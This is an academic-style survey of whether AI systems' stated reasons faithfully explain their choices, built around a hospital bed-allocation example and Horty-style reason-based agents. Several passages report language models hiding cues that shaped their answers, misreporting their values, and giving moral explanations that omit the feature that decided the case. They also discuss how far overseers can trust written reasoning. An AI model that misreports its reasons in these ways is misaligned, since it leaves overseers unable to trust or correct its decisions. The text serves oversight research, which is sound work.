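Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith, who all co-wrote the 2022 paper, defend their side again in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, written with Maximilian Schlüter. They argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because these work so well for them. The 2022 paper suggests how this premise could lead to reasons. In it, Baum and colleagues held that a system that works well responds to facts that are normative reasons, and does so across a broad range of situations, so its good recommendations are not just luck. One might then claim that if an agent's allocations follow the hospital's promises, whatever those promises require, the promises faithfully explain the allocations.

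Working well is not enough to make an explanation by reasons faithful. The wolf classifier tends to be right when wolves appear in snow and huskies don't, and agent two would work well in a hospital where people always had an even chance of discovering a broken promise. The claim therefore depends on which situations the system has to get right. If those situations include patients who can't complain and false stories in the newspaper, agent two does not respond robustly to promises, and the claim correctly implies that promises don't faithfully explain its choices.

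A harder case is a system that gets every possible situation right by looking up the answer. Suppose the hospital stores a table with one allocation for each possible combination of facts, filled in to match agent one. No step in the lookup gives any weight to a promise, so the system fails the term test, though it passes the other two. "Because we promised" still seems fairly faithful here, since every patient would be treated as the explanation implies. The system is harder for the doctor to correct, though. With agent one she can change the 5 to a 7, but here she would have to rewrite the table.

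In practice, nobody can check every situation. If the doctor tries fifty cases, she can only infer what the system would do in the others. Looking inside the system helps her do this. If she finds an entry of −5 for every broken promise, she learns something about cases she has never run. Passing the term test is valuable largely because it is evidence that the system would also pass the difference and prediction tests.

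Robust responsiveness also describes how a system generally behaves, while an explanation is often about a single occasion. Suppose agent one once loses its connection to the hospital's records and falls back on alphabetical order, which puts A first. The explanation "because we promised" fits the agent's usual policy but is false in this case. To explain that allocation faithfully, the agent would have to record what it based the decision on at the time.

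### Reading reasons off neurons

A neural network has no labelled entries like agent one's −5, but Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a way to compute something similar. A neuron is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each input. Hornischer and Leitgeb treat each neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others, with a calculable strength.

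They begin by choosing a set of situations, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations across all these situations. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true. To find out how strongly the neuron supports the proposition, they start with a probability for each situation, multiply it by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength depends on how much this changes the odds of the proposition:

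strength = ½ log (odds afterwards ÷ odds before).

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of which show a 3, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 start even and become e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the strength is ½. Hornischer and Leitgeb give an example of strength 2.36 from a network that classifies handwritten digits. That strength multiplies the odds by about 112, so if one image in ten shows a 3, the probability of a 3 rises from 10 to about 93 per cent.

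A single neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, which is useful because neurons often take part in more than one concept. A group's vector is the sum of its neurons' vectors. The calculation only requires running the network on the chosen inputs, whereas sparse autoencoders, a leading alternative, take a lot of compute to train.

To check that these strengths are faithful, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the neurons' activations and watched the output. They used LeNet, a classic digit-reading network, trained to over 99 per cent accuracy. When an image showed a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction to their current ones. For every digit except 1, this made the network's answer wrong every time. They then tried to make the network output a particular wrong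 digit by altering the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it. This is much harder, because only one wrong answer counts as a success. It worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits and less well for 3, 4 and 9.

They also trained a second LeNet, this time also rewarding it when its output neurons were strong reasons for the right digits. It was as accurate as the first, and the harder intervention now succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time for every digit. It was also better at reading images with noise designed to cause mistakes. With a moderate amount of noise, it read 78.6 per cent correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for a network with ordinary training. With more noise, the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 per cent.

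Their other main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and sentences from film reviews. They identified the positions in the model's internal state that most strongly supported "this is positive" or "this is negative", then altered ten of them in the last layer while the model classified 500 new sentences. Without the alteration, the model was right 91.2 per cent of the time. The alteration changed 97.9 per cent of its correct "positive" answers to "negative" and 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" answers to "positive".

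These experiments apply the difference test to a network's internal parts, and the method does well on it. The sentiment test is less demanding than it looks, because when there are only two answers, anything that spoils one tends to produce the other. A flip therefore doesn't show that the neurons carried the opposite sentiment. The digit experiments distinguish spoiling one answer from producing a particular other one, and there the success rate fell to about 60 per cent. The changes to the neurons were also large. In the first digit experiment, a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and a current one of 2 would have been set to −5.5, a value the network may never reach by itself. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe their experiments as aiming for breadth over depth, and propose tests on bigger models and harder tasks.

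The method finds epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. In a hospital agent, a neuron might strongly support the proposition that the hospital promised A the bed, but the agent might not use this when it allocates the bed. To show that the promise was a reason for the choice, an engineer would have to alter such neurons and see whether the bed then went to B.

She would also have to choose the situations carefully. Because a proposition is just a set of situations, two propositions that are true in exactly the same situations count as the same proposition. If the sample comes from the hospital's files, and every promise there carried a risk of discovery while nothing else did, then "we promised" and "people might find out" are the same proposition, and any neuron that supports one supports the other equally. The method can distinguish agent one from agent two only if the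 sample includes the unconscious patient with no family or the brother who lied to the newspaper.

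## Tests of whether language models act on the reasons they state

If the hospital had built its agent on a language model, the doctor could not look up a penalty for broken promises, as she can with agent one. Any weight the model gave to promises would have come from training on a vast amount of text and from feedback on its answers. Researchers have tried to infer such models' values from their choices, and have tested whether the reasons the models give are the ones they act on.

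### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers presented the pairs in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate the probability that a model would choose one state over the other.

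They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, around an average μ and with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1 point more than y and both have a variance of 0.5, this comes to Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

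Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal states. This gives some support to the mentalistic reading, on which utilities are real quantities inside the agent, but a network can contain information without using it to choose.

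The fitted utilities matched the models' answers less closely when the models answered freely. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time on questions such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum.

The best-known result is that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country that relates a model's utility to the number of lives saved there. They add that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright. If the exchange rates are real, the denial would be a serious case of a model misreporting its values.

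### Whether the question produced the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the exchange rates came from the format of the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others, much as in the original experiment. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

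This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. But the forced choices still mean something, because a model with no leaning should have chosen at random. A hospital with one bed and two patients has no neutral option either, so the doctor may need to know how a model leans when forced to choose. The experiment also shows how much the "A" or "B" format assumes, since a model that can only reply with a letter can't express the kind of underdetermination that Kozlovski describes.

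In another experiment, which matters more for oversight, Khan and colleagues had five models rate job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, with and without giving reasons first. Asking for reasons significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. A hospital that asks a model to give reasons may therefore get different allocations.

### Later replications

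A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

Several models also strongly favoured an option because it was listed first, or because it was listed second. Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically, which is sensible for measuring preferences. But the bias would still affect an agent's actual decisions about which patient gets a bed, as it does for the hospital agent that favours the top of the list. A fitted utility that leaves the bias out therefore makes the agent look more principled than it is.

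Language models have also shown stable preferences in financial choices. In experiments described in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models picked one asset from a menu that gave each asset's expected return and standard deviation. The results broadly support treating the models as agents with measurable preferences, though those preferences may not suit the person whose money it is.

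The most damaging evidence comes from testing whether these preferences affect what models do outside the choice experiment. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the promised outcomes compared pairs of entries, one written for each kind of outcome.

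The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were able to do better, since a plain appeal to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. Attaching a generally harmful cause to success made the writing worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other contexts. A defender of the utilities could say that a model need not believe in an imaginary sponsor, or that effort is the wrong place to look for a preference between outcomes. Those objections are fair, but a defender who makes them accepts that the utilities describe how models choose between descriptions, and someone would have to show separately that they govern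 anything else.

### What an approximate fit leaves open

One objection to expected-utility maximisers was that they cannot truthfully say "because we promised", since total expected utility determines their choices. This objection applies only if the total produces the choice. For language models, researchers calculated a total afterwards that roughly matches the choices. A model might make those choices in some other way, like the allocation system that consulted a list of doctors' rules and contained no utilities. So the objection does not show that a language model's "because we promised" is false.

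The doctor can't use the fitted utilities in place of the model's reasons either, because they have no separate entry for the promise. They also fail on some choices, about one in 18 in Zhou and Ackerman's data, and those choices could be important. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether a model acts on the reasons it states.

### Asking a model how it weighs errors

Medical diagnosis allows an unusually exact test, because a model can state its priorities as numbers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and let them diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Choices alone do not reveal a model's priorities, since a model may diagnose readily because it rates the disease as likely or because it gives great weight to avoiding a missed case. The researchers therefore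 asked separately for the probability of disease, and then worked out which weights for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral would best explain the decisions.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out, so deferring has the lowest loss. At a probability of 0.6, the expected loss for diagnosing falls to 0.4, which is below the 0.5 for deferring, so the model should diagnose.

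The decision implied by the fitted costs matched the model's actual decision in 61 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these matches were easy to achieve because the models deferred nearly every time in some settings, and a very low cost of deferring fits that pattern whatever else the model values.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they would weigh a missed case relative to a false alarm. The stated ratios matched the models' decisions much less often than the fitted ratios did, in 24 to 58 per cent of cases when the question was general and 28 to 60 per cent when the model was considering a particular patient. The gap was widest for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, whose general answer matched 24 per cent of its decisions, compared with 82 per cent for the fitted ratio. All the models tended to overstate how much more weight they gave to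 missed cases. Human doctors might also struggle to put a number on this ratio, and a model that states the wrong ratio could still be right that it gives missed cases more weight. But an overseer would have learned more about how heavily one of these models weighed each error by studying its decisions than by asking it.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes the decisions moved the wrong way. Supplying the true probability of disease made the decisions much more consistent, so that they matched the fitted costs in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. But it also changed those costs, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. In expected-utility theory, a new probability should not change the utilities. A hospital that gave its agent better forecasts might also change how the agent weighed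 a promise.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most tests of stated reasons look at words instead of numbers. Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether this text could be trusted. They planted cues in multiple-choice questions, for example by making "(A)" the correct answer in every worked example. The models' answers shifted towards the cued option, but their reasoning gave other plausible grounds and did not mention the cue.

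Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to think at length in writing before they answer. They added hints to the questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. The other cases are clear failures of the difference test, because the hint changed the answer but someone who read the reasoning would not have learned that there was a hint.

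Both models are now old, and the method works only when cues change a model's answers, which happens less and less with newer models. If a model ignores every cue, researchers have nothing to measure, although its explanations may be no more faithful than those of older models. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its published 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

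### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote that admission in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and propose a measure that does not depend on tricking the model. This version of the prediction test measures how much an explanation improves predictions about similar cases.

They began with a model's answer to a question, such as whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain has heart disease, and its explanation. They then took a second patient from the same records who differed from the first in at most two features. Another model, the predictor, had to guess how the first model would answer for the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. *Normalised simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

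gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean that the explanation made prediction perfect, and a negative gain would mean that it misled predictors on average.

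Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, which covered three medical conditions, income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, and raw accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. Bigger models gave more faithful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

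Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently cannot be predicted perfectly. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an ideal predictor could do given this inconsistency. The ceilings were 78 and 91 per cent, while the measured gains were about 35 per cent, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

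These results are better than the hint experiments would suggest, but a further comparison makes them harder to interpret. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

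A model's explanations of its own decisions do seem more useful for predicting its behavior than another system's explanations, but only slightly. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a system that had taken no part in the decision. The models may be so similar that one model's reasons are nearly true of the others. Or the explanations may be useful mostly because they are good guesses about why anyone would give that answer, as an after-the-fact reconstruction would be. Either may be acceptable to an overseer who only wants predictions, as long as the guesses remain accurate in unusual cases.

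Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and in 6 to 9 per cent for most of the stronger ones. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In that dataset, at least, the explanations seem to mislead because models describe their main criteria badly, and there is little sign that the explanations conceal prejudice.

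The gain is an average, so it can be high even for an agent that nobody should trust. Suppose the doctor could predict 60 of agent two's next hundred decisions without an explanation. If she believes "because we promised", she will predict 90, a gain of 75 per cent, which is twice the best result in the experiment. But all ten of her remaining errors will concern patients who cannot complain. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

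### Moral explanations are the least reliable

The gain was lowest, at 6 per cent, on the moral dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. On the diabetes questions it was 43 per cent. The comparison may not be exact, because the moral data have a different structure and the researchers had to process them separately. But they cite earlier work that also found models less faithful on ethical questions.

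In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let it continue. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

People readily recognise the stated principle as moral, and philosophers have defended versions of it. But it didn't govern the choice, since it recommends continuing in both cases. The victims' sex made the difference, and GPT-5.2 had not mentioned it. If a hospital's agent kept a bed for a man "because we promised" but would have broken the promise to a woman, the doctor would not learn from this explanation that the patient's sex mattered. She could find out by running the case again with the patients'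 sexes swapped, but the explanation gives her no reason to try that.

### Good moral reasoning and its effect on the answer

A model can also reason well about a moral problem without acting on its reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' written reasoning on 1,000 moral scenarios, using experts' criteria for what a good discussion of each should include or avoid. The scores for reasoning and for final responses had a correlation of 0.47, so either score explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. A hospital that inspected only the final response would learn a limited amount about the reasoning behind it.

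A separate experiment tested whether the reasoning affects the choice by replacing the model's own reasoning with text by human experts. The model's choice changed in 1 to 9 per cent of cases when the experts argued for its original choice, and in 81 to 92 per cent when they argued against it. *MoReBench* presents this as a sign that written reasoning is likely to be faithful in moral cases.

*RFEval* (2026) builds a similar intervention into its definition of faithfulness, which requires that altering the reasoning alters the answer. The reasoning and answer must also take a consistent stance, with an identifiable reason for any change. According to a summary in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), the RFEval experiments found that reinforcement-style training can reduce faithfulness without changing accuracy.

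Tests of this sort can show that the stated reasoning affects the decision, but not that it gives the agent's real reason. Suppose agent two first writes "we promised A the bed, so A keeps it", and a second component reads this line and allocates the bed accordingly. Changing the line would change the allocation, so the line passes the test. But agent two wrote it because it expected people to find out about a broken promise. To discover that, the doctor has to vary the facts of the case and see which line the agent writes.

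### Whether models respond to the right features

Most moral tests present a dilemma in which every detail matters. Daniel Kilov, Seth Lazar and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes models look better than they are, because the models don't have to find the morally relevant features themselves. The researchers compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard dilemmas, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When they hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. Hospital records are more like the second kind of case. A note that somebody promised A the bed might be one line in forty pages about blood tests and meal preferences, and an agent could miss it.

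Models also respond to features that ought not to matter. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate earlier findings about trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. The experiment gave OpenAI models the same dilemma in four wordings, a hundred times each. Changing the wording shifted the share of utilitarian answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. Some of this shift may reflect refusals, which a question can trigger if it sounds like a request for advice. Even so, a model's answers to one wording are not enough to describe it as utilitarian or to predict how it will treat a promise.

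A change of verdict is harder to judge when the story itself changes. *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that altered people's accounts of moral conflicts to see when a model's verdict changed. Of the reversals that followed changes of content, 58 per cent changed whether the model blamed the narrator. Models tended to blame narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves or tried to justify themselves. This could be a superficial reaction to tone, but blaming self-critical narrators more could also be reasonable, since an admission of fault is some evidence of fault. The paper acknowledges that its changes to the accounts mix new moral evidence with rhetoric.

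The most useful experiment for an overseer would combine these approaches by changing one morally relevant feature at a time, such as whether anyone made a promise, and checking whether the verdict and the stated reason change together. No 2026 study seems to have done this systematically. Mayne and colleagues come closest with their moral dilemmas, but they use the first explanation to predict the second verdict and do not measure whether the second explanation changes to match. A hospital could run such an experiment on its own agent fairly cheaply. It would need a few hundred old cases, each written with and without the promise, and would have to vary the risk of complaints independently.

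### How far overseers can rely on written reasoning

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems depend on people or other software reading what a model writes while it reasons. The evidence on whether models state their reasons faithfully comes mostly from settings in which the model had nothing to gain by misreporting them. Mayne and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations that are fairly faithful in such settings would remain so if a model were trying to hide something. Their results support using explanations to form expectations that an overseer then checks against the model's behaviour, but not treating a sensible explanation as proof that a decision was sound.

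Developers may be able to train models to state their reasons more faithfully. In an analysis of one open model, Olmo 3, Mayne and colleagues found signs that faithfulness increased during the later stages of training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training meant to make a model's reasoning predict its answers in altered cases. In one example, a user has expressed an opinion and the model gives the answer the user favours. Before the training, its reasoning did not reveal why. Afterwards, the model first argued for the opposite answer, which it gives when the user expresses no opinion, and then wrote that it was deferring to the user. It still gave the answer the user favoured, but readers could now tell from its reasoning that it would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

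## Agents designed to act on explicit reasons

Training may bring a language model's stated reasons closer to its real ones, but engineers can also build an agent that must work through explicit reasons before it acts. Its explanation is then a record of the reasoning that limited its choice, so no separate component has to write one afterwards. A group based mainly in Saarbrücken has designed several such agents, using a logic for conflicting reasons that the philosopher John Horty published in 2012.

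### Reasons as default rules

Ordinary logic copes badly with conflicting reasons. Suppose a hospital's agent holds that anyone with a promise must get the bed, and also that whoever would benefit most must get it. If A has the promise, B would benefit more and there is only one bed, these principles contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Horty instead treats each reason as a *default rule*, whose conclusion stands unless another consideration interferes. The hospital-bed case needs two:

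- *The promise rule*: if the hospital has promised the bed to A, keep it for A.
- *The benefit rule*: if B would benefit more, give the bed to B.

The agent also has a list of facts, including that the bed cannot go to both patients, and a priority ordering of its rules. In this example, the hospital has ranked the promise rule above the benefit rule.

To find out which rules to follow, the agent supposes that it accepts some set of them and checks whether the set holds up. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, summarise the definitions it needs:

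- A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, excludes its own.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that bind under it. With two rules, there are four sets to check, and both rules are triggered in all four.

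| Rules the agent accepts | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Benefit | Promise |
| Promise | Benefit | Benefit | Promise |
| Benefit | Promise | Benefit | None |
| Promise and benefit | Both | Benefit | None |

Only the set containing just the promise rule holds up, so the agent must keep the bed for A. It can report that the hospital promised A the bed, that B's greater benefit was a reason to give the bed to B, and that promises have priority. The doctor learns more from this than from "because we promised", since it includes the overridden reason. The explanation also passes the difference test. If the doctor deletes the promise, only the benefit rule binds and B gets the bed. A false newspaper story about a promise doesn't change the decision, because no rule mentions the hospital's reputation.

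Now suppose A releases the hospital from its promise. Under these definitions, one rule can defeat another only by supporting an incompatible action, so the release can't defeat the promise rule, because it is not a reason to give the bed to B. The designer can instead change the premise of the promise rule to "the hospital has promised the bed to A, and A has not released it from the promise". After a release, that premise is false and only the benefit rule binds. Horty's full theory also has rules that exclude other rules from consideration. Either way, the log shows whether the promise lost to a stronger reason or no longer counted, which a score of 7 to 6 could not show.

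The ranking is strict, so a promise outranks any benefit, however large. A hospital that disagrees can add an emergency rule, "if B will die without the bed, give it to B", and rank it above the promise rule. Combinations of reasons are harder to handle. Suppose B has also waited longer and has young children at home. The promise outranks each of B's three reasons, and together they count no more than one alone. If the hospital thinks that together they should outweigh a promise, someone has to write a rule for that combination, whereas an agent that adds up scores would combine them automatically.

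### From reasons to actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues combine Horty's logic with such an agent. In their example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

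At each step, a reasons module receives labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge", and works out which obligations the agent cannot fulfil together. It then finds the binding rules and removes every action that breaks them. For example, if the agent must wait for a person on the bridge, the module removes "down" and leaves "left", "right", "up", "pull out" and "idle". The reward-maximising part of the agent chooses from the remaining actions. Engineers call this kind of filter a shield.

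If nobody has ranked two conflicting rules, the agent has two acceptable sets of rules to act on and picks one at random. A person, called the moral judge, can then correct it by saying what it should have done and why. For example, if the agent waited at the bridge while somebody drowned, the judge says that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent adds the rule that it should rescue someone who is drowning, if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

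The doctor could teach the hospital's agent the emergency rule in the same way, by telling it that B should have had the bed because he would otherwise have died. This is much easier for her than deciding whether a promise is worth 5 points or 7. But the agent ranks the new rule above *every* rule it followed on that occasion. If it had also been following a rule that infectious patients get single rooms, the emergency rule would now outrank that rule too, even though the doctor never considered whether it should.

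Overseers who disagree cause a worse problem. Suppose the day doctor teaches the agent that benefit outranks promises, and the night doctor later teaches it the reverse. Taken literally, the procedure would rank each rule above the other. Each rule would then defeat the other, so neither would bind and the filter would let everything through. Horty's logic does not allow such loops, and Baum, Dargasz and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

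### Tests in a grid world

The 2024 proposal contained no experiments. In a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a version of the agent and tested it on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has separate neural networks for delivering the package, rescuing people and predicting which actions would push somebody. When the binding rule is to rescue, the rescue network takes control. When the binding rule is not to push anyone, the prediction network filters the delivery network's choices. A program stood in for the human judge and taught the agent both rules, with rescue ranked higher.

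In 1,000 test runs, the agent always delivered its package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs that called for one. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times and detected a conflict between its obligations in the same number of runs, so it was doing what its reasons required.

Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with a single network trained on one reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. The network also always delivered its package, never pushed anybody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs that called for one. It had learned that there was time to let the bridge clear first. It had also learned where a passer-by was going to fall in, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before the fall.

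The rival clearly achieved better outcomes. Dargasz replies that the rival was exploiting peculiarities of one small world, and that a judge who does not know how long people can stay afloat has good reason to put rescue first. She then made drowning random and started every run in the dilemma. With a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the reason-based agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people. With a 30 per cent chance, it completed 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. It kept putting rescue first because probabilities play no part in its reasons, which Dargasz acknowledges as a limitation. The explanation "someone was drowning" would have been equally faithful at both settings, so an overseer would have had to look at the results to notice that the policy was working much less well.

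The reason-based agent could not be compared with its rival in the random worlds, because the method for calculating the rival's reward works only when each action has a fixed result. That calculation also exceeded a two-hour limit on a nine-by-nine grid with more people, where the reason-based agent still made 568 rescues in the 577 runs that required one.

Another test is more troubling for faithfulness. Dargasz trained the agent in a world with two bridges and a person standing permanently on the left one, then moved the person to the right one. The agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. The rule against pushing was presumably binding throughout, since somebody was on a bridge, but the prediction network had not learned that stepping onto the right-hand bridge would break it. A log of the agent's reasons would therefore have included an obligation not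 to push anyone even while the agent was pushing someone.

The judge and the agent could also understand the same rule differently. The judge took the rule against pushing to mean staying off an occupied bridge, while the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge therefore kept sending corrections to a reasons module that already had the right rule. A hospital could have the same problem if its agent correctly concluded that it must keep the bed for A, but then moved him to a "provisional" list whose beds the ward staff treat as free.

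### When the reasons leave several options open

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to agents of almost any kind, including language models. A moral module uses Horty's logic to determine which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk of harm". The original agent chooses a particular action, such as dialling a number, and a guard blocks it if it is not of a permissible type. A moral advisor, who could be an overseer or a committee of experts, supplies the corrections.

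Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two rules: protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds a rule to report such risks, ranked above the privacy rule. The next time, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked reporting the risk against following his wishes, so the module permits either. The original agent then decides, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is or by considering which option better serves its own objective.

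Suppose the hospital used this design without ranking the promise rule and the benefit rule. Both allocations would be permissible, and an agent rewarded for short stays might choose A because he will leave sooner. It could report "because we promised", and that explanation would pass the doctor's simplest test, since without the promise only the benefit rule would bind and B would get the bed. But if A's expected stay became longer, B would get the bed even though the promise still held. To explain its choice faithfully, the agent would have to report that the promise made it permissible to keep the bed for A and that it chose him for his shorter stay.

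The moral module's log contains only half of that explanation. The other half comes from the part that maximises reward, and if that part is a neural network, its reasons are as hard to find as any other network's. Jahn and colleagues could reply that morality often leaves a choice open, and that practical grounds can properly settle it. That is reasonable when the module permits several options because all are acceptable, but in the hospital and therapy cases it permits them because nobody has yet decided which reason is stronger. An overseer should be able to tell these situations apart, so the module ought to mark unresolved conflicts in its log and perhaps refer them to her.

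The reward-maximising part can also learn to plan around the moral rules, and to some extent it has to. Dargasz trained one delivery network without the filter. When the filter was then turned on, the network kept trying to cross an occupied bridge and never delivered its package. A network trained with the filter on took the other bridge and always succeeded. But a hospital's agent that also kept the hospital's records might learn that failing to record promises left it more freedom.

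Jahn and colleagues illustrate their architecture with examples but do not report tests of it. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents follow it, and whether real overseers can supply the advice.

### The normative agenda

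An overseer has to decide which reasons to give an agent in the first place. The normative agenda that Baum and colleagues propose in their 2026 account of oversight has four kinds of content. For the research leader and her correspondence agent, they might look like this:

- *Purposes*: answer routine messages and keep her calendar manageable, with the calendar taking precedence if the two conflict.
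- *Authorisation boundaries*: the agent may decline meetings but may not accept paid work on her behalf.
- *Considerations*: she values mentoring, confidentiality and the group's reputation.
- *Escalation triggers*: the agent passes a message to her if it is unsure who the sender is or if a journalist asks about unpublished results.

The considerations guide the agent when the more specific instructions do not settle a case. Baum and colleagues think of them as defaults in Horty's sense. For instance, the agent may normally decline unexpected media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues don't expect her to foresee every such exception, so she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda after each run.

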